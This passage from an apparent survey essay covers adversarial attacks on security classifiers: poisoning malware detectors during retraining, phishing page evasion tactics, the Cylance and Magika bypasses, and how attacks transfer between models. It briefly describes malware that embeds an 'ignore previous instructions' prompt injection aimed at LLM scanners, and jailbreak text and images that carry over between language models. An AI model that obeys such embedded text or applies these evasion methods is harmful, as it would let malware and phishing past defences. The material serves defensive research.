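In the first round, the attacker releases 1,000 malicious files that score 6, and all of them get through. Analysts later label every one correctly. The average score of malicious files falls to 8.5, and the threshold falls to 5.75, a level that blocks about 4% of harmless files.

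In the second round, the attacker releases 1,000 malicious files that score 5. The detector misses these too, and analysts again label them correctly. The average score of malicious files is now 7.33 and the threshold is 5.17. The detector blocks 14% of harmless files and would still miss a malicious file that scores 5.

If the attacker kept sending files with a score of 5, the threshold would eventually approach 4. The detector would then catch them, but it would also block a third of all harmless files. The defender could refuse to lower the threshold below 6, but then the attacker's files would keep getting through. No threshold works, because malicious and harmless files now overlap on the only score the detector uses. If the detector had a feature that separated them, retraining could converge on an accurate boundary, at least until the attacker learned to change that feature too.

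Real detectors respond similarly to the mix of training data. When Pendlebury and colleagues removed harmless apps from MaMaDroid's training data until half of it was malware, missed malware fell from 5,689 apps to 2,689, but false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. The experiment involved no attacker, but an attacker who floods a detector's training data with real malware could also make it miss less malware and raise more false alarms.

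An attacker can also mislead a detector about which features matter. Nelson recounts how, in 2006, Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise viruses. They added irrelevant features to the malicious samples it trained on. One of Polygraph's learning methods then treated these features as a necessary part of the virus, so it missed later copies without them. Another method could learn to block harmless traffic that had the same features.

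Yang and colleagues test a version in which the attacker adds a pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a platform from which the defender collects training data. Analysts correctly label the programs harmless, so the detector may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware. Because the defender retrains on the least familiar files, the harmless programs must look unfamiliar enough to be chosen, while the later malware must look familiar enough to avoid inspection. Retraining may help the attacker, since the drift detector also learns from the altered programs.

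### What online learning guarantees

Nelson and colleagues thought online learning theory would suit the retraining problem. In this theory, the defender runs several detectors, called experts, and learns the correct label after each verdict. The defender then gives more weight to the experts that have done well so far. The defender's regret is how many more mistakes the defender makes than the best single expert.

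For K files and M experts, a standard method that chooses an expert at random according to the weights keeps the expected regret to at most

√(K · ln M / 2)

With ten experts, the bound is about 107 extra mistakes in 10,000 files, or 1.1%, and about 1,070 in a million files, or 0.1%. The bound holds even if an attacker chooses the files and controls some of the experts' predictions.

Malware detection violates the assumption that the correct label arrives after each verdict. Labels arrive weeks or months late, most files never reach an analyst, and some malware stays labelled as harmless. An attacker can use the delay to repeat a successful attack many times before any of the detector's weights change. The basic version also treats a false alarm and a missed virus as equally bad, although a defender can assign them different penalties.

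Other limits would remain even with instant labels. If every expert misses the same malware, the defender can have no regret and still miss all of it. The theory also compares the experts on the files that arrived, but the attacker might have sent different files if the defender had relied on a different expert.

### Hardening a detector that adapts

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to handle drift. AdvDA converts a program into an image and extracts features from it with a neural network. During training, another network is trained to classify files as old or recent from these features. AdvDA learns features that make this difficult, so that what it learns from many labeled old files also applies to recent ones.

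Each month, Li and colleagues trained AdvDA on 500 labelled files from that month and on files from before the drift, which included malware from March to May 2024. They then tested it on the following month's malware, for five test months from August to December. In each test month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

The white-box attack, projected gradient descent, changed the image directly by up to 2/255 or 8/255 per pixel, so the altered image may not correspond to a working program. The black-box attack, MalGuise, altered the program itself by redirecting function calls through added code that has no effect. It used the detector's scores to choose which calls to redirect.

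Li and colleagues fine-tuned AdvDA on examples of each attack. The table gives averages over the five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The two versions trained on image attacks both used altered copies of old and recent files.

| Hardening | Image attack at 8/255 succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Image attacks up to 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
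| Image attacks up to 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Hardening against one attack did not help against the other. Training on MalGuise gave the detector no protection against image attacks. Training on image attacks made no clear difference to MalGuise, since even the fall from 12.9% to 10.2% is small compared with the variation between months. Protection also depended on the size of the change. The version trained on changes of 2/255 let through only 3.2% of image attacks of that size, but 75.9% at 8/255.

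MalGuise's 12.9% success rate against the unhardened AdvDA is surprisingly low, since it had succeeded more than 90% of the time against the raw-byte detector MalConv. Li and colleagues think AdvDA's image network is largely insensitive to small, local changes, and that AdvDA's search for features common to old and recent files smooths them out further. An attack designed for this kind of detector might do better.

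Attack success rates also leave out malware that a detector misses even without an attack. Of 1,000 new malicious files, the unhardened detector would catch about 703 if they were unaltered and 612 if MalGuise altered them all. Training on recent MalGuise samples would raise the 612 to 664. Training on old samples as well gives the lowest attack success rate in the table, but the detector would catch only about 303 files, and each update takes 18.4 hours instead of 0.24. These counts are rough because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught, which left 54 files in one test.

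### Combining detectors that fail differently

Since each kind of hardening stopped only one attack, Li and colleagues suggest running two hardened detectors and treating a file as malware if either one flags it. They have not tested this. In principle, an attack could evade the pair no more often than it evades the stronger of the two, which would mean about 5% of the time for MalGuise and 12% for image attacks at 8/255. But an attacker who knew about both detectors could look for new changes that evade both. False alarms would also increase, since two detectors with false positive rates of 1% could together flag up to 2% of harmless files.

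The proposal resembles Nelson's idea of combining learners that share few weaknesses. Another approach is to train the members of an ensemble on data from different periods and combine their weighted verdicts. This may help with drift, but detectors that use the same features may also miss the same malware.

The benefit of adding detectors is easy to overestimate because the detectors may fail on the same files. If an attack gets past each of three detectors 20% of the time and their failures are independent, it gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. If they always fail on the same files, it gets past all three 20% of the time. An attacker who can test files against all three will look for files that they all miss.

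Evidence is mixed on whether combining different detectors makes them harder to evade. DeepTrust, the winner of the 2025 Android competition, caught more altered malware than its strongest network did alone. But when Tramèr and colleagues retested image classifiers trained to differ from one another, the classifiers all failed together. Commercial products also share blind spots, since about 70 of them missed the same 6,315 files in the EMBER2024 challenge set. Joyce and colleagues searched for such files deliberately, so the count doesn't measure how common they are. No experiment seems to have established how different detectors must be to resist an attacker who studies the whole group.

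### Measuring drift and adaptation together

Existing experiments cover only parts of the retraining problem. *TESSERACT* tests detectors on apps spanning three years, but the apps' developers could not react to those detectors. Li and colleagues attacked a detector in five months but never added the altered files to the next month's training data. Yang and colleagues retrained on an attacker's files, but only once, and they assumed that every file added for retraining came from the attacker.

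A fuller test would run for many months. Each month, the attacker would study the current detector and release altered malware that still works. Analysts would label a limited number of files after a realistic delay, and the detector would retrain on them. Researchers would then repeat the test over the same months without the attacker. The difference in missed malware and false alarms between the two runs would measure the effect that deliberate adaptation adds to drift.

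Suitable data are hard to find. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the creation date of malware is generally unavailable, so researchers often use the date a service first saw it. The harmless files that Li and colleagues used have no collection dates, so their test could not include changes in ordinary software. EMBER2024 has dates for both kinds of file but contains only their features and other metadata, so researchers who want to build working attacks must download the programs separately from VirusTotal. Even the months without a simulated attacker would include some adaptation, because that malware's authors were already trying to evade the detectors of the time.

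## Phishing pages and what real attackers do

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, and many of those attacks follow a model's gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether criminals also use gradients. The question came out of the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then studied a commercial phishing detector, Facebook's spam detector and an evasion contest.

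### A hundred pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known website to collect passwords or card numbers. Browsers block many of these pages using lists of known addresses, but a list can't include a page that nobody has reported yet. Some security companies therefore also check whether a page looks like a famous brand's site.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such detector. The detector compares each page with stored pages from the brands it protects and allows any page identical to a brand's own. It gives every other page a score for how likely the page is to imitate a brand, then blocks pages with high scores and allows those with low scores. Pages in between go into a queue for analysts, whose verdicts help to improve the detector.

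In July 2022, a security company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of them were unlike anything in the training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. They selected 100 of the remaining pages, and two researchers tried to infer how each page's author had avoided detection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts.

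| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined tactics. Anyone with an image editor could use most of these tricks, and phishers have known them for decades. The tricks defeated only one component of the company's system, and other parts still identified the sites, according to the case record in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems (PromptRiskDB, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*).

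Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer may never learn which attempt failed or why. The query attacks described earlier would be hard to run against such a system because they need an answer to every query.

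### The 2021 evasion contest

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which skilled participants received ten phishing pages and had to get each one past seven models that examined its HTML. The altered page had to look identical to the original in Chrome, and a model's estimated probability of phishing had to fall below 0.1. Each success earned one point, and ties went to the contestant who had made fewer queries.

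Four of the nine contestants scored the full 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers' testers had needed about 5,000, although they knew something about the models. Submitting a complete entry takes 70 queries, so the winner used only 250 for everything else.

The winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, converted each phishing page into a block of encoded text and mixed it with lines from the Bible to make the distribution of characters look natural. A short script rebuilt the original page in the visitor's browser. Ryan Reeves, who came third, tried a list of popular websites until he found one that all seven models accepted, Adobe's homepage, and hid the phishing page inside its code. Both relied on their knowledge of how web pages work and did not need gradients.

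The winner was also the last of the leading teams to submit, and Reeves was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because saving queries can take a lot of time. The contest's rules also encouraged teams to save queries. When Kaspersky's team joined, the leader already had 70 points from 343 queries, so the team ruled out standard attack methods that would have used more, though a criminal with unlimited queries might have used them.

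### Whether altered pages still fool people

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the United States. Half of them each saw screenshots of seven legitimate pages and eight ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw seven legitimate pages, four phishing pages that the researchers had altered, and four evasive pages from the collection of 100. The alterations had all evaded a detector that the researchers built.

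| Phishing page | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, made by real phishers | 63% |
| Altered: new background | 50% |
| Altered: small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered: password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Altered: spelling mistakes | 85% |

Spelling mistakes were the only alteration that clearly made the researchers' pages easier to recognise as phishing. People seldom noticed the other alterations, even when they correctly identified the page as phishing. Of 89 comments on pages with a new background, three mentioned the background. Participants were slightly worse at judging pages for brands whose websites they visited often, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident.

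The real evasive pages fooled fewer people than ordinary phishing did. Blurry and missing logos may be partly responsible, but only 9% of the comments about these pages mentioned the logo, while 22% mentioned the text. The pages may simply have been badly made. They imitated only eight of the fifteen brands in the study, so the comparison with ordinary phishing is not exact.

A phisher may still gain from a change that puts off many victims if it gets the page past the detector. Yuan and colleagues' detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, so if 1,000 people followed links to such pages, about 20 would see one and about 10 would be fooled. If the altered pages got past the detector, a misspelled one would fool about 150 people out of 1,000, and one with a new background would fool about 500.

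These figures probably understate how many people a page would fool outside the study, because the participants knew they were looking for phishing. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most people easily recognised the poorly made pages, but some of the better ones deceived almost everyone, including IT experts. Yuan and colleagues object that answers may be unreliable when participants don't know the purpose of the test. The Draganovic study also had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison.

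### The attackers in research papers

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. They found 88 on adversarial machine learning, of which 78 considered only deep learning. Just three papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in dollars, counting only expenses, and none measured the human effort involved. Papers on attacks usually counted queries, and papers on defences reported how much performance declined.

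The papers also used the same terms for different attackers. A white-box attacker knew the model's design, parameters and training data in one paper, but did not have the training data in another. A third paper used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew almost everything except the training data. One black-box attacker had no similar data to build a surrogate model from, while another already had models trained for the same task. Results for two "black-box" attacks may therefore describe very different levels of danger.

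Others have made similar complaints before and since. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that researchers should base their threat models on attacks against real systems, such as spammers' deliberate misspellings. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system.

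### Why attackers would choose the cheapest method

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a criminal will use the easiest method that works. If blurring a logo gets a page past the detector, the criminal has no reason to build a program that calculates the best change to every pixel. This gradient calculation may not even take the most effort. They quote a comment that the harder part is engineering many different attacks that don't share an obvious signature.

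Attackers who already have the access that a gradient attack requires can often do something simpler. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to change a patient's cancer diagnosis. Secretly altering a medical scan to fool a model is much harder than altering the patient's record. Malware writers can also use ready-made packers to hide a program's contents without knowing anything about machine learning.

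In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and normally can't query it.

The argument is more convincing about gradients than about optimisation in general. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's file scanner, points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. A defence that only hides gradients would not stop this. Simple methods can also be weak, however. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that low-effort, realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detection by 3% to 10%, and that some detectors were unaffected by the most realistic ones.

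### Documented evasions of deployed products

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past Cylance's antivirus product. They had reverse-engineered the product and found that it strongly favoured files containing text from a particular video game. SC Media reported that Cylance had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. The researchers copied text from the game's main program and added it to the end of malicious files.

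This worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on almost 90% of a larger sample of 384. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). Cylance disputed that the method was a "universal bypass", but acknowledged and patched the flaw three days after publication, according to a vulnerability note by Spring.

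Raff and colleagues regard the bypass as a rediscovery of the good word attack that Lowd and Meek described in 2005. They also consider it one of the few cases that call for a robust model. Anyone can buy home antivirus software and study a copy, and a company can't easily prevent this. A monotonic detector would have resisted this attack, as long as no feature let added text lower the malware score.

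The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* describes a different weakness in Proofpoint's mail filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Researchers trained a copy of the filter on these scores and used the copy to learn which emails would score favourably. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the resulting emails got past the live system. Raff and colleagues still rate the risk as low because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's product.

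Researchers carried out both of these evasions, and neither shows that criminals used the same methods. Criminals did defeat a Chinese government system that used facial recognition to approve invoices. They stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate live faces, and obtained $77 million, according to Raff and colleagues. That attack required more technical effort than blurring a logo, but the reward was much larger.

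Some malware now contains messages for AI scanners. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a malware sample containing instructions for any language model that analysed it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. The models Check Point tested did not follow these instructions. Later that year, Koi Security reported a malicious package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, that included a sentence saying the code was legitimate. Adding such text takes almost no effort, so attackers may include it even if it rarely works.

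### Attacks that defenders do not see

We can't use the 100 phishing pages to estimate how often criminals use sophisticated attacks, because they came from pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The sample therefore leaves out phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless. Those are the most successful evasions, and carefully optimised attacks would be most likely to appear among them.

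Researchers also cannot easily infer a phisher's method from the resulting page. A phisher may blur a logo by hand, copy a blurry image by accident, or run a program that tries thousands of changes and selects blurring. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to ask the phishers to be certain. They found no evidence of gradient attacks, but write that real attackers may compute gradients and "we cannot prove it (yet)".

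Public databases have a similar bias, because they contain only attacks that someone noticed, recognised as attacks on a model and chose to publish. Researchers have good reasons to publicise a bypass, while criminals want to keep one working. The Cylance bypass in the AI Incident Database, for example, was a demonstration by researchers.

### What happens when sophisticated attacks become cheap

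Suppose a manual trick costs a phisher $50 and gets 30% of pages past a detector, while an optimised attack costs $10,000 to develop and gets 90% through. If each page that gets through earns $20, the optimised attack earns an extra $12 per page on average, so it becomes more profitable than the manual trick only after about 830 pages. If an AI agent reduces the development cost to $500, that number falls to 38.

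If engineering is the part of an attack that takes the most work, it is also the part that AI agents are most likely to make easier. The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2025 could break some published defences. But there seems to be no published record of criminals using agents this way against a deployed detector, and an attacker still needs some information about the target.

Phishers can also share engineering work through phishing kits, which are ready-made tools for running phishing sites. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes kits that automatically change a page's layout, background, logo and colours. One kit gives the page a new title each time it loads. A kit's developer has to solve the engineering problem only once, and every customer benefits. A method that takes little skill to use may therefore have taken much more skill to create.

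### Estimating an attacker's costs

In 2010, Nelson asked how a defender could accurately specify an attacker's costs. The user study measures one of these, the victims lost when a phishing page is changed. An ordinary phishing page fooled 49% of participants and a misspelled one fooled 15%, so spelling mistakes lost the phisher about 69% of potential victims. Changing the background lost almost none. A game-theoretic defence could use these figures as the penalties for each change, instead of assuming that a large visual change carries a large penalty.

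Other burdens on the attacker are harder to estimate, including time, the price of new accounts and web addresses, and the risk of getting caught. Defenders can guess that common tactics place little burden on attackers, but they see only the tactics their system flags. A new phishing kit can also change these burdens overnight.

Nelson's other question was how far these defences depend on a rational attacker. The classifier that Dalvi and colleagues designed in 2004 shows the danger. It estimates how much spam will arrive in the form x′ by adding up every original message x that a rational spammer would change into x′:

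P(x′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would turn into x′

Suppose spammers start with 1,000 copies of a plain sales pitch. Ten legitimate messages have the same features as the plain pitch, and 20 have the same features as a version padded with innocent words. An ordinary filter blocks the plain pitch because 1,000 of the 1,010 messages with its features are spam. Padding takes little effort and gets past this filter, so a rational spammer would pad all 1,000 copies.

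The classifier of Dalvi and colleagues is designed on the assumption that spammers will pad their messages. Under that assumption, 1,000 spam messages and only 20 legitimate ones will arrive in the padded form, so the classifier blocks that form. The plain form will include ten legitimate messages and no spam, so the classifier delivers it. A spammer who sends the plain form therefore gets every copy through, whether out of laziness or because they know how the classifier works.

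The defender can fix this by assuming that a share q of spammers won't disguise anything. The defender then expects 1,000q plain spam messages and ten legitimate ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the classifier should block the plain pitch whenever q is above 1%. If blocking a legitimate message is 20 times as bad as delivering spam, q has to be above 20%. The result depends on the mix of attackers, which the defender must estimate from incomplete data. Most of the 9,000 uncertain phishing pages showed no clear sign of deliberate evasion, so it would be a mistake to assume that every attacker optimises.

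### How worried businesses should be

Surveys suggest that few organisations prepare for these attacks. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites one in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The two figures may come from the same survey. Grosse presented another survey at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, with a title that included "Why do so?", a typical response to the idea of securing these systems.

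These answers are better evidence of how prepared practitioners are than of how many attacks occur. Practitioners are unlikely to report an adversarial example if they don't know what one is. Yuan and colleagues make the related criticism that interview studies rely on practitioners' own understanding of the subject.

Raff and colleagues argue that most businesses don't need robust models yet. They compare the cost of the mistakes that an ordinary model and a robust one would make. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

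z < p · A

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the business should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for robustness. The best CIFAR-10 models fall far short of this. The most robust one loses almost six points on unaltered images and still fails on about a quarter of attacked ones. By the same reasoning, it would make fewer mistakes overall than the best ordinary model only if attacks made up more than about 7% of inputs.

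But a successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues note that a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster will move it out of reach. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, their model gives a limit of

z < r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

The business in the example should accept a loss of up to 8.7 points when r is 10, and up to 48 points when r is 100. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls to 0.94 points even when r is 100. The recommendation therefore depends on r and the share of inputs that are attacks, and businesses rarely know either. These limits leave out the extra cost of training a robust model. Raff and colleagues include it in a fuller version of the formula, and robust models then look even less attractive. The comparison also uses accuracy, which can hide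 a large increase in false alarms.

Raff and colleagues chose the values in their risk assessment partly by judgement. They rate evasion by attackers with limited knowledge as realistic, but consider poisoning unrealistic for an average company and white-box attacks impractical. They suggest cheaper precautions, such as requiring users to register, retraining regularly so that attacks stop working, and adding rules that don't depend on machine learning. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. Many makers of security software are in this last group, and attackers have a reason to study their products.

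### No shared record of attempts

All these calculations depend on p, the share of inputs that are attacks, which is unknown. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies estimate p by checking a random sample of their model's decisions. If a company examines 1,000 pages that its detector accepted and finds no evasions, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of accepted pages are evasions. But if the detector accepts 10 million pages a day, almost 30,000 of them could still be evasions.

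Larger samples would give a better estimate, and companies could pool their results. Apruzzese and colleagues call for more cooperation between companies and academics, and for forensic methods that could identify how someone made an adversarial example. Companies may hesitate to share their logs because the logs may contain private data and could help attackers learn what works.

The public catalogues describe individual incidents, mostly successful ones, and give no count of all attempts. A useful shared record, which does not appear to exist, would include failed and successful attempts, the altered files or pages, any queries that preceded them, and the verdict of each layer of the system. It would also need a random sample of ordinary traffic to reveal attacks nobody had noticed.

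## Gmail's file scanner and attacks that transfer between models

Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week. Running every malware detector on every file would take too much computing power, so the scanner works in stages. A fast check first compares each file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. If nothing matches, other programs identify the file's type, such as PDF document or Windows program, and a specialised scanner for that type examines it more closely.

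Magika is a small neural network that identifies file types, which Google released as open source in 2024. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) describe a version that chooses among 113 types. It reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and its average F1 is 99%. They estimate that it sends several million files a day to Microsoft Office malware scanners that would not otherwise have received them.

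In October 2025, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind published an attack on this system in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. They targeted Magika instead of the scanners that look for malware.

### Sending a file to the wrong scanner

Getting malware past a specialised scanner is laborious because attackers usually have to disguise what their program does. Magika only identifies the type of file, so an attacker can fool it by changing bytes that don't affect how the file works, and leave the malicious part alone. A malicious PDF altered this way still opens as a PDF on the victim's computer, but Gmail may have sent it to a scanner for Windows programs.

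Suppose the right scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the wrong one catches 5%. If Magika sends 99% of malicious PDFs to the right scanner, Gmail catches about 94% of them. If an attacker gets 90% of them sent to the wrong scanner, Gmail catches only 14%, even though the scanners haven't changed.

Fratantonio and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers might use the public Magika model to find small changes to a file that mislead it. Gmail added Magika anyway because it identified many important file types more accurately than older tools. Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the public version, and confirmed this by sending files and watching what happened. This gave them white-box access to part of a commercial security system. They present the case as an exception to the rule that real attackers have easier options than computing gradients.

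Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), came from research on language models. Zou and colleagues developed it in 2023 to find text that makes a chatbot obey harmful requests. GCG also suits files because they, like text, consist of discrete symbols. It uses the gradient to pick promising replacement symbols, tests some of them, and keeps the best.

Nasr and colleagues tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type. When they ignored whether the files would still work, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them. They then tested seven common formats, requiring the altered files to remain valid. Magika eventually misidentified every file, and 13 changed bytes were enough in 90% of cases. Although 13 bytes is a tiny part of a large file, it is almost 1% of what Magika reads.

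The 90% figure measures Magika's mistakes, not how much malware Gmail delivered. To test the whole system, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect and altered it to mislead Magika and Gmail's other file-type checks. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled. Some of the changes would make the file harder for certain victims to open, so the attack might be less effective in practice.

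The Gmail team gave permission in advance, and the researchers sent malware only to themselves. They helped fix the weakness before publishing and did not release the attack code.

### Giving Gmail a different model

After the attack, Google could keep Magika public but run a different, private version in Gmail. An attacker would then have to train surrogate models and hope that files altered to fool them also fooled Gmail. Nasr and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew Magika's design and training method and could collect similar training data. Against such an attacker, the usual defences did not work well.

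| Difference between the public and private models | Result |
|---|---|
| Different random starting values | With ten changed bytes, an attack built on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time; many surrogates together worked almost as well as a direct attack |
| Different network design | Fewer attacks transferred, but using surrogates of varied designs made them more successful |
| Bytes read from secret positions | Success rose above 90% with enough surrogates (the researchers trained up to 4,096) |
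| Adversarial training | Attacks succeeded almost every time once they changed more bytes than the training had covered |
| Public model trained to have different gradients | Helped against one surrogate, but attackers could train more in the same way |

Adversarial training also made Magika less accurate on ordinary files. Training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. At Gmail's scale, even a two-point drop would affect a vast number of files.

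The defence that worked best uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes, using a secret key and repeated rounds of substitution and mixing. Gmail's private model divides its 1,536 bytes of input into 96 blocks and applies a single AES round to each before passing them to the neural network.

One round of AES with a fixed key keeps identical blocks identical and often leaves similar blocks somewhat alike, so a network trained on scrambled files can learn to recognise their types. Full AES encryption, which takes at least ten rounds, would hide the patterns that the network relies on. An attacker without the key can only train surrogates on files scrambled with other keys. Changes that mislead those surrogates look different under Gmail's key and usually don't mislead Gmail's network.

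The researchers tested this by training 512 surrogates with different keys and searching for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time, whereas five bytes had been enough for 90% against the undefended model. They say that one round does not heavily affect accuracy, but more rounds reduced it significantly. Scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Google now uses this defence in Gmail.

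Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, however, that malware authors don't have to keep their changes small, and that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes. The defended model also made mistakes on files with large random changes, so some of the remaining 20% may be ordinary errors. The defence doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the key or who can send enough queries to Gmail itself.

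### Why attacks transfer

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as a transfer attack only if the attacker sends no queries to the target model while preparing the altered input.

One explanation is that the two models have similar gradients. Let g be the target's gradient and θ the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker makes a small change of length ε in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss, the target's loss rises by about

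ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

If the gradients of the surrogate and the target point the same way, the attack works as well as a direct one. At an angle of 60 degrees it is half as effective, and at 90 degrees it has almost no effect. A change that fools many surrogates is more likely to transfer because it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one of them.

Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn similar relationships between inputs and answers, so they also tend to have similar weaknesses. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is true of weaknesses to changes in the input, but not necessarily of weaknesses to changes inside the network.

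Suppose one network represents an input as the pair (2, 5) and outputs the first number, while another represents it as (5, 2) and outputs the second, so both output 2. If an attacker adds 3 to the first number inside the first network, its output rises to 5. The same change inside the second network gives (8, 2), and its output is still 2. But if both networks compute the same function, any change to the original input changes both outputs by the same amount.

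Gupta and colleagues prove this for networks whose internal representations differ by an invertible linear transformation. If the representations have H numbers and the transformation is a random rotation or reflection, the best internal attack on one network changes the other's output by only about √(2/(πH)) times as much as it changes the first's, on average. With 4,096 numbers, that is 1.2%, and half the time the change is in the wrong direction.

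The proof also helps explain Gmail's defence. Two networks with different keys can give the same answers on nearly all ordinary files, but attacks on the input are certain to transfer only if the networks' answers also match on altered files, and scrambling seems to make those answers differ.

### Images, text and models that use both

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values, and their results mostly fit this explanation. Changes to the images transferred well between classifiers, but changes to the internal layers mostly did not. Attacks on the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer.

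With language models, they compared ordinary text with "soft prompts", lists of numbers that go directly into the model in place of words. Zou and colleagues had found that text designed to attack an open model also worked to some extent on GPT-4 and other commercial models of the time. But soft prompts that made one model answer harmful requests had almost no effect on others.

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text. Gupta and colleagues found that images that broke one such model's restrictions could also work on others when the models represented pictures in sufficiently similar ways. Such images had failed to transfer in two earlier studies, which made vision-language models seem like an exception to the transfer of attacks between models. In many of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers and passes them to a language model, so an altered picture acts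 more like an attack on the model's internals.

Text attacks on vision-language models transferred much better. The researchers built attacks using two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. The same attack could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Attacks tended to work better on models built from the same language model.

These are all examples of transfer between models. Transfer between tasks is a stronger claim. It would mean, for example, that a picture altered to fool an object classifier also makes another model answer questions about the picture wrongly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) includes such question-answering systems in its tests. An attack's search method can also transfer between domains. Nasr and colleagues adapted GCG from chatbots to files, but they still had to run it on Magika, because text that misleads a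 chatbot would have no particular effect on a file-type detector.

### What makes transfer easier or harder

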